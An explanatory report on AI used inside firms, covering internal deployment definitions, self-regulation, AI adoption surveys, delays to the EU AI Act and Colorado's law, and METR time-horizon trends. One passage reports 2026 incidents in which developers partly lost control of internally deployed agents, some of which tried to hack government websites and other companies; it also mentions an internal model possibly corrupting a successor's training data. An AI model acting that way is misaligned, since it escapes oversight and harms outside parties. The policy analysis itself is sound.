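# AI Used Inside Firms: Why Regulation Lags and What Self-Regulation Can Do

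## What internal deployment and self-regulation mean

Internal deployment means using an AI system for real work inside an organisation without offering it to outsiders. A bank that sorts its own loan files with a language model has deployed the model internally. A chatbot on the bank's website is deployed externally, because customers or the public can use it. Much AI law was developed around external deployment and imposes duties when a product reaches the market. Meanwhile, firms adopt systems for their own use faster than governments write, apply and enforce statutes, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. Until the law catches up, firms largely set the rules for their internal systems. Self-regulation means that a firm or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. How far the public can rely on those rules depends a good deal on who is using the AI and who bears the consequences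 when it fails.

### Internal and external deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment narrowly, as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system must also be in operation, which excludes tools still in development. The paper focuses on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and contrasts what they sell with what they run for themselves.

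Before selling a model, the developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and limits on use. Its own researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. They can also let the internal version do things that no customer's version can, such as read the company's private code or launch training runs. Customers use the model through a metered and logged interface, whereas an employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or let it call on other AI systems. Customers' tasks keep the model away from the developer's own data and infrastructure, but the company can apply it to detailed records of user behaviour or to the design of the next model.

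For a regulator, visibility matters most. Users, researchers and competitors can find faults in a public product without its maker's cooperation, but outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them about a purely internal system. Kwon and Casper find gaps of scope, timing and information in laws that assume a product on a market. Limited visibility also makes it hard to check how internal systems differ from public ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), whose definition Kwon and Casper follow closely, describes its own account of these differences as speculative. Parts of that account have since found support. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes helpful-only versions without safeguards.

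*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects definitions that differ on how exclusive the use must be. Meta counts only models that its own personnel alone can use, while researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, allow for use by a few outside experts. Exclusive use can also be temporary, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had in house for about six months before the public had access. Other models may never be released.

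Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internal deployment by a model's task rather than by whether the developer alone has access to it. A model counts as internally deployed when its developer uses it for privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if anyone can buy the same model. They keep the term "unreleased model" for one that outsiders cannot get. This division seems better because a public model with its filters off and write access to a training pipeline carries risks that the version on sale does not, and a definition based on exclusivity would leave it out. Unreleased models pose a separate problem because hardly anyone outside the developer has had the chance to test them.

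All of these writers assume that the firm using the AI also built it. Writing aimed at ordinary businesses uses "internal deployment" more loosely. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools used by an organisation's staff, such as coding and research assistants, from tools that deal with its customers, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Stix and colleagues accept that a firm can deploy even off-the-shelf software internally, but they set most such tools aside as unlikely to cause severe harm. That is reasonable in a study of catastrophic risk but too narrow for regulation in general, because an off-the-shelf hiring tool can still treat thousands of people unfairly. In this report, internal deployment therefore includes both developers running their own models and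 any company using AI at work.

Many of these systems are agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats the process. The loop lets an agent change its approach when something fails, but it also means that nobody has specified in advance exactly what the agent will do.

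The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, divides most duties between providers and deployers. Article 3, in the European Commission's text, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. One firm can hold both roles, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Pistillo points out that the researchers' term "internal deployment" is generally broader than the Act's "deployer".

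### Three example firms

Three invented firms make the differences easier to follow.

A retailer trains no models, but it buys a tool to rank job applicants and uses agents to reorder stock from suppliers. Under the AI Act, the retailer is the deployer of the hiring tool and the vendor is the provider. Shoppers use neither system, but both affect people and companies outside the firm. How much the retailer controls depends on where its agents operate. In the scheme that Reid and colleagues propose, the retailer governs everything as long as its agents deal only with each other. Once they trade with suppliers' agents on a marketplace, it relies on rules that all the participants have accepted. On the open internet, its agents may deal with parties that nobody vouches for. The retailer can therefore lose control by changing where its agents operate, even if they become no more capable. It is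 somewhat ahead of its peers. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that most limited agents to productivity work for staff or to narrow, tightly guarded roles with customers.

A company is *frontier-adjacent* if it does not train frontier models but adapts them, has early access to them, or gives agents built on them wide permissions. A hypothetical software company would qualify if it had early access to a frontier model that the developer had not released, trained the model further on its own code, and let agents built on it edit and run programs across its systems. The nearest real case is Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had an early version in internal use from 24 February 2026 and in April released the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan at that point to sell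 it generally. The hypothetical company not only has early access to a model but also adapts it.

Frontier-adjacent firms don't fit the usual definitions well. When a developer gives a model to a partner, the developer is deploying it externally to a private customer, but the partner is using it internally. The public sees neither the deployment nor the use, and a rule that covers only what developers do in house, or only what reaches the open market, will miss the partner.

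The last of the three is a frontier developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of the scale of this use. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The companies disclosed these figures voluntarily and chose their own measures, so the figures are better for showing the direction of change than for comparing the companies.

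### Kinds of self-regulation

The Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, defines self-regulation as corporations designing and enforcing the rules they are subject to. Writers disagree about whether the "self" can be a single firm. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the legal and economic literature, notes that the word literally covers standards a single firm's management sets for itself, but that lawyers normally mean some collective constraint. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) follows the lawyers and counts only groups of firms, whole sectors or professions. For AI inside firms, the definition must include the literal sense, because individual companies set so many of the working rules for themselves.

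Ogus places forms of self-regulation on two scales, independence from government and legal force. The first scale is a convenient way to order them if we broaden it slightly to cover the involvement of anyone outside the firm.

Self-regulation can be as narrow as one firm's policy. The retailer might decide that a recruiter must read every application the tool ranks low. Frontier developers have safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The firm writes such a policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

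An industry code binds several firms to a common promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, though each wrote its own. METR counts four more that joined later. A code covers only its members. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI in use, notes that a self-regulatory body cannot reach a provider that stays out, a company that runs a model on its own machines, or one that fine-tunes a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are openly available. A code written by frontier developers for themselves would probably leave out both the retailer and the software company.

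With certification, an outside body checks the firm against a written standard and vouches for the result. This differs from voluntary review, in which a company and the government exchange information about a model. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) separates such review from accountability, which usually requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes in the United States, so it has an interest in the argument, but the distinction holds up because a developer can show officials its model for a few weeks without agreeing to meet any standard.

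Whether certification counts as self-regulation is partly a matter of taste, but the choice affects how self-regulation is rated. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* includes certification schemes among the forms of self-regulation and its shared variants. *Beyond Training* rates self-regulation the weakest of the four arrangements it compares, but that rating applies to self-regulation without outside checks, because its definition excludes independent auditors and accredited laboratories. It acknowledges that including them could raise the ratings.

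Supervised self-regulation lies at the far end. A private body still makes and enforces the rules, but a public authority approves them and can overrule or replace the body. The familiar examples are in finance. The OECD describes schemes that a firm must join to get an operating licence, so a member can no longer leave and keep trading. Governments can back these schemes by revoking the licence of a firm that breaks the rules. The looser term "co-regulation" covers any sharing of the regulatory role between government and industry. According to an earlier OECD (2002) review, it usually works through a law that refers to or endorses a code of practice.

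Legal force, Ogus's other scale, does not necessarily increase with outside involvement. Law and self-regulation are often parts of the same scheme. California and New York now require large frontier developers to write and follow a plan for managing risk, but, as Delaney and colleagues note, neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan, so each company chooses the content of a rule that has the force of law. The EU's AI Act combines law and self-regulation differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into concrete duties, and that industry plays a substantial part in shaping both.

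### Harm inside the firm and harm outside it

An externality is a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. According to Ogus, a firm's own standards need no legal force if suppliers compete, buyers are well informed and there are no externalities. The objection to private rule-making grows stronger as the rules begin to affect third parties.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent misreads a sales trend and orders ten thousand garden chairs in November. The retailer pays for the chairs, so its managers have a strong reason to prevent a repeat, and its owners can replace managers who don't. A regulator has little to add, because the only question is whether the firm is competent to run the agent.

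Now suppose the hiring tool marks down people with gaps in their work history, many of whom were caring for relatives. The retailer may never notice, since it still fills its vacancies. The loss falls on the applicants, who had no say in the choice of tool and may not know it exists. Even a very competent retailer would face the question of what entitles it to decide alone how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable, a question that does not arise with the garden chairs.

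Employees fall somewhere between, because they are inside the firm but do not run it. Ogus suggests that self-regulation may suit risks where those who create them and those who bear them can bargain easily. Workplace safety is the standard example, although some of the studies in the survey found that protection declined in small or non-unionised firms. A warehouse union can negotiate over software that sets its members' pace of work, whereas rejected job applicants do not know one another and have nothing to withhold from the firm.

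Internal deployment can also cause harm outside the firm. Pistillo and colleagues report that 2026 brought the first series of real-world incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems to a limited, containable degree. All of them began in internal deployment, and in some the agents tried to hack government websites and other companies. Harm can also reach outsiders later, for example if an internal model corrupts its successor's training data and the developer then sells the successor. The software company faces a more ordinary version of this risk, since a flaw that its agents write into a product reaches every customer who installs the update.

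Distinguishing harms that stay inside a firm from harms that reach outsiders need not hand every business decision to the state, even though nearly everything a firm does affects somebody outside it. A supplier who receives a mistaken order, for example, can enforce its contract. Any test of legitimate self-regulation has to start from outsiders' claim to a say. That claim is stronger where they can neither see the decision nor bargain over it, and strongest where money also cannot repair the damage. Somebody must also judge in advance whether a harm will stay inside the firm. With an internal system, that judgement falls first to the firm's own staff, who may be the only people in a position to know.

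## How fast firms adopt AI and how slowly laws take effect

About one in five US businesses used AI in the spring of 2026. The European Commission first proposed the EU's main duties for AI in hiring, lending and other sensitive uses in 2021, and they will start to apply in December 2027. The gap between adoption and regulation depends on what counts as adoption and which stage of law-making one measures from. It also differs greatly between a retailer and a frontier developer.

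### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 19.8% on 3 May 2026, after it had moved between 17% and 20% since December. Between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. About 40% of information businesses and 34% of finance businesses used it, compared with about 14% of retailers. The example retailer, with its hiring tool and purchasing agents, is therefore in a small minority of its trade.

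Growth is harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about AI used in any business function. Under the old wording, Fortune (2024) reported a rise from 3.7% of firms in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) calculates that adoption under the old wording grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of just under 10%. Under the new wording, the December figure was about 18%. The change in wording accounts for much of that jump, since reported use in manufacturing was 159% higher in the new series than in the old one. Treating the rise from 3.7% to 19.8% as a single trend would therefore exaggerate how fast firms took up AI, although growth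 was fast even within the old series.

In the EU, 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* gives earlier Eurostat figures of 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023 and 13.5% in 2024, so adoption barely changed for two years and then more than doubled in the next two. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, where the share rose by 14.5 points in a single year (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of enterprises, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The American and European totals are similar, but the Census Bureau includes the smallest firms and Eurostat does not, so a US figure on Eurostat's basis would probably be higher.

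Other American surveys give much higher numbers. Allen compares three of them, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a fourth figure by weighting the Bureau's survey responses by employment.

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | Firms using AI, each counted once | 18% |
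| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Firms using large language models, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Firms using any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

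Weighting matters because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce. A large bank that adopts AI adds one firm to a firm-weighted count but tens of thousands of employees to an employment-weighted one. Allen thinks that sampling and units of analysis explain most of the disagreement. Weighting itself seems to play a smaller role, because weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Question wording and the choice of respondent probably explain much of the rest. Executives may count small trials that a Census respondent would ignore, and may feel pressure to report that their firm is keeping up. Around one in ten Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Staff who use AI without telling management could also widen the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms,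 but Allen doubts that they explain much of it, since executives themselves report such high use.

A regulator planning inspections needs the number of firms, so the Census share is the better guide. The 78% is closer to an upper bound on the share of workers who might have access to AI through their employer. Neither figure measures how much work a firm has handed over to AI. A company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot and a company whose agents place orders without approval each count as one adopter. In the executive survey, respondents most often said they used AI for no more than an hour a week. Agents still had limited roles at most of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted.

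### Agents and unreleased models at frontier developers

Frontier developers have moved much further. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of merged code.

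These figures measure activity. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's ratio, then 3.1, counts the hours that agents run and does not measure discoveries or successful experiments. Similarly, a share of merged code counts a routine test the same as a change to the training process, and does not show how carefully anyone read the code before accepting it.

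*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. An organisation can therefore use agents all day and still need people for much of the difficult work.

METR, an evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence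 METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but legislators who read them cannot examine the redacted evidence, much of which METR warns had several plausible interpretations.

Developers may also use a model before anybody else can. In the cases described earlier, the wait was about six months for GPT-4 and no more than about nine weeks for Mythos Preview, which then went only to selected partners. Two cases are too few to establish an average, and developers decide which dates to disclose. But even in nine weeks, thousands of agents could write a great deal of code, and a law that applies only once a model goes on sale does not cover that work.

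### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still negotiating the text. They added rules for general-purpose models, reached a political agreement in December 2023, and formally adopted the Act in spring 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 39 months after the proposal.

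Few duties began on that day, because the Act gives each group of rules its own application date. The rules for high-risk systems had the longest preparation period. These systems are either stand-alone systems for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend heavily on technical standards. For example, the Act requires such a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an engineer cannot test for that without knowing what to measure and how. European standards bodies are supposed to supply those details. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A provider can comply without a standard, but must then devise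 its own tests and persuade an authority that they are good enough. Large companies can afford this, but a small vendor of hiring software may struggle. The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. According to its preamble, standards and the creation of national authorities were running late, which would have raised the cost of compliance and put effective application of the duties at risk. Postponing the duties took the EU about eight months, while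 adopting them had taken more than three years.

| Rules | Original application date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
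| New ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The law firm Steptoe stresses that the amendment left the Act's existing obligations in place. But the amendment postponed the high-risk duties of both providers and deployers, so a retailer that uses an AI hiring tool gets the same 16 extra months as the tool's vendor.

Some systems will stay exempt even after the high-risk duties begin. Under the amended transition rule, a high-risk system already on the market or in service by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The rule applies to the type and model of the system, not to the individual copy. If the vendor first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, a second retailer could buy the same version in 2029, and neither company would take on the high-risk duties as long as the design stayed the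 same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Private firms have no such deadline, so the postponement also enlarges the group of exempt systems by adding whatever vendors launch during the extra 16 months. The rule oddly rewards vendors for leaving an ageing tool alone, because a significant redesign would end the exemption.

Enforcement begins only after a law applies, and it takes further time. An authority has to exist, learn of a possible breach, investigate it and hear the company's side. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, more power over systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order access to such a system, inspect premises and impose fines. Most other deployers, including the retailer, remain under the supervision of national authorities, whose late setup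 helped cause the delay.

The original date was hard to keep because the standards were late. Legislators had chosen to depend on those standards by writing broad requirements and leaving much of the technical content to bodies whose timetable they did not control. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, either firms will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time.

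The new ban in the same amendment applies much sooner, about four months after the amendment entered into force. It covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators could name the conduct they wanted to stop, whereas a duty to manage risk properly takes longer to put into practice because somebody first has to decide what "properly" means for thousands of different systems.

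### Colorado and the federal dispute over state laws

Colorado's experience shows that a law can be delayed even when it does not depend on technical standards. In May 2024 the state passed a broad act on AI in high-stakes decisions, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The act would have covered the retailer's hiring tool, even though customers do not use it.

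Governor Jared Polis signed the act with stated reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before any firm had to comply with the original duties, they replaced the act with a narrower law focused on notice, explanation and human review, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU and Colorado both moved a compliance deadline shortly before it arrived, but for different reasons. EU legislators kept most of the high-risk requirements and gave firms more time to meet them, while Colorado's legislators reconsidered the requirements themselves. In both places, companies that prepared early spent money to meet a date that then changed. After repeated delays, firms may learn to wait until the last moment, which makes the next deadline harder to keep.

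The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, or at least from regulating it differently from one another. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the provision then failed to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. The order criticised Colorado's act by name.

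An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can displace one, and Congress has not passed a general override, so state AI laws still bind firms unless a court blocks them. Supporters of an override reasonably complain about cost, because a company that hires in twenty states could face twenty sets of rules for the same tool. But an override without a federal replacement would remove the existing rules and restart the legislative process.

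### What a 16-month delay means in model progress

METR's time horizon is a popular way to express how fast AI is progressing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

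The EU postponed its stand-alone high-risk duties by 16 months. If the length of task that AI models can complete half the time kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 22-fold over that period (2^(16/3.6)). A model that could complete a one-hour task half the time in August 2026 would have a successor in December 2027 that could complete a 22-hour task equally often.

That factor depends heavily on the doubling time. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At 89 days, the same delay would bring about 44-fold growth. METR's estimate for the whole series, including the slower early years, was about 196 days, which gives a factor of less than 6. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans moved the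 doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) has also warned that its results grow more sensitive to analytical choices as models solve more of its tasks, which is one reason it added harder ones.

A 22-fold increase in the time horizon does not mean that models become 22 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

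The trend also covers a limited kind of work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

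Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's forecasts rely on a conversion from a separate index of benchmark scores, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. It is still believable that the forecasts were too long, because work inside a company comes with unclear instructions and missing information, which test designers usually remove so that they can score the result.

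A measure of AI capability, however accurate, does not measure deployment. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, a horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have more than doubled, while the AI adoption rate measured by the Census Bureau varied by no more than three percentage points. Firms have to buy the tools, connect them to old systems, train staff and decide which uses to allow. A frontier developer can skip some of these steps because it builds the model and employs the people best able to use it.

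Risk depends on what a system may access, whom its mistakes affect and whether somebody can catch them in time, so a system that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily riskier. The retailer's hiring tool can do harm without ever completing a task that would take a person an hour. An agent with a very long horizon could do less damage if it had access only to copies of files. The calculation does show that a rule drafted with today's systems in mind may first apply to systems that work differently. For instance, a deployer's duty to have a person oversee each decision means something different for a tool that ranks applicants than for agents that make hundreds of linked decisions overnight.

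### The pacing problem and its critics

The pacing problem comes partly from steps that people want lawmaking to include. Legislators consult those affected, negotiate with opponents and give firms time to prepare, while a company can adopt a tool as soon as a manager approves it. Cutting those steps would make law faster, but it would also remove chances to find mistakes. Ordinary firms also take years to adopt AI, and most still reported not using it in 2026. At frontier developers, however, agents took over much of the coding while the EU was still waiting for its standards.

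David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting earlier may not help. While a technology is young, society can change its course easily but does not know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, people have invested in the technology and built their work around it, and change has become slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

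AI rules can come too early or too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most firms had any practical experience of general-purpose models, and negotiators had to rewrite part of it. Late rules can be hard to follow because firms have already reorganized their work around AI. If a retailer has cut its recruitment team because an AI tool sorts applications, a new duty to have people review them means hiring and training a team again. At a company where AI writes most of the code, a rule restricting the practice would disrupt nearly every project.

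Some critics reply that the gap is smaller than it looks because general laws apply to AI as soon as firms use it. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program made the choice, and contract law covers a supplier who receives a mistaken order. The American judge Frank Easterbrook similarly argued in 1996, about the internet, that lawyers should apply sound general rules and not invent a special body of law for each new technology, particularly one they understand poorly.

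This reply works well when somebody knows about the harm and can prove its cause. The supplier has the order as evidence, but a rejected applicant may not know that a tool was involved. General law also tends to address harm after it happens, which suits a disputed invoice better than an agent that breaks into another company's systems. The fact that general law applies immediately weakens the claim that internal AI operates in a legal vacuum, but there is still a case for duties to test systems, keep records or inform people.

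Others argue that waiting can prevent bad rules, and the EU's 2026 amendment partly supports this view. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the original wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Parts that only assist users or improve performance no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health, safety or property. The amendment also relaxed the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, after legislators concluded that strict obligations did not suit every firm. If the high-risk duties had applied on the original date under the original definition, some manufacturers would have paid for assessments that the EU now considers unnecessary.

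Delaying regulation is useful only if the authorities learn something in the meantime. The EU learned from consultations and from companies preparing to comply. It would learn much less by waiting for more evidence about unreleased models, because developers hold most of that evidence and can withhold it, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. The delay must also leave the authorities free to decide later. Exempting every system launched before the deadline makes that harder, because it gives vendors and their customers a legal reason to keep the older designs.

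The case for waiting is therefore stronger for some rules than others. A detailed accuracy standard for hiring tools can do harm if it is wrong, and an extra year may improve it. A duty to report what kinds of AI a firm runs internally, and what has gone wrong, needs far less technical agreement and is fairly easy to amend. Collingridge put more faith in keeping decisions easy to correct than in better forecasts. Early reporting duties fit that advice because they give legislators knowledge they would otherwise lack while change is still easy.

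## Which laws reach AI used inside a firm, and what regulators can see

Whether a law covers AI that never leaves the firm depends largely on what triggers the law's duties. Product-safety duties usually begin when a product is sold, and discrimination law usually applies when people are treated unequally, while recent American laws on frontier AI depend mainly on the size of a developer and its models. But a trigger works only if the regulator can find out that it has been met, and for internal systems this is often harder than writing a law that covers them.

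### "Own use" in the AI Act

The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product law that it means making something available. On that reading, a developer that gives its staff in Dublin access to a new coding agent would have put the agent into service. The Act's definition of an AI system supports this reading because it depends on how a system works, not on who uses it. Pistillo still treats the question as open because the Act, unlike California's law, does not clearly state that it covers internal systems.

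A firm does not necessarily avoid the Act by running its system abroad. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU, wherever the system comes from, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. If a Californian developer's research agents work on American servers and the company sends their results to its Paris office, the Act arguably applies. If neither the agents nor their results reach the EU, the Act probably does not apply until the developer offers something there.

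Pistillo also considers the bolder argument that internal use can count as "placing on the market". The Act's definition of making a product available includes supply for use in a commercial activity, even free of charge, and the Commission's guidelines give a model used for internal processes as one example. But Pistillo admits that this reading leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The words "for own use" give the Commission a firmer basis.

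Falling within the Act's scope brings few duties by itself. A few practices are illegal for everyone, including using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Most of the heavier duties apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The list of high-risk uses includes the retailer's hiring tool but not its purchasing agents, which spend the company's money without human approval. Leaving them out is sensible when a mistake only means an unwanted order. But because the list is organised by field of use, not by how freely a system can act, it also omits the software company's coding agents, whose mistakes can reach every customer.

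### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of a firm that uses a high-risk system. From December 2027 the retailer will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the tool appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the retailer must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, which some would otherwise never learn.

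Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment, and deployers will have to report the results to the authority that supervises the market. The regulator will therefore learn that a particular firm is about to use a particular kind of system. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to notify the authority. The vendor of the hiring tool must register it in an EU database, but private employers do not have to register their use of it.

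### The exemptions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer testing a new model can rely on Article 2(8). Once the developer uses the model to write training code for its successor, the model is in service, and only Article 2(6) could still exempt it.

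On Pistillo's narrow reading of Article 2(6), a model that also answers customers' questions does not qualify, because it has more than one purpose. The Act's preamble also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. Because the Act defines neither term, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes trials in a pilot plant and improvements to a production process. By analogy, training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would be scientific, while using a model to get more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

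The analogy is useful but has problems, several of which Pistillo points out. The Large Hadron Collider is far larger than laboratory scale, yet it is not product development. EU data-protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and the development of technology. If purpose alone decides, a discovery that began as pure research may still end up in a product the next year. The word "sole" is probably more useful to a regulator than any definition of science, because a developer that trains a general-purpose model to sell it will struggle to show that research was the model's only purpose, even if its researchers were the first to use it.

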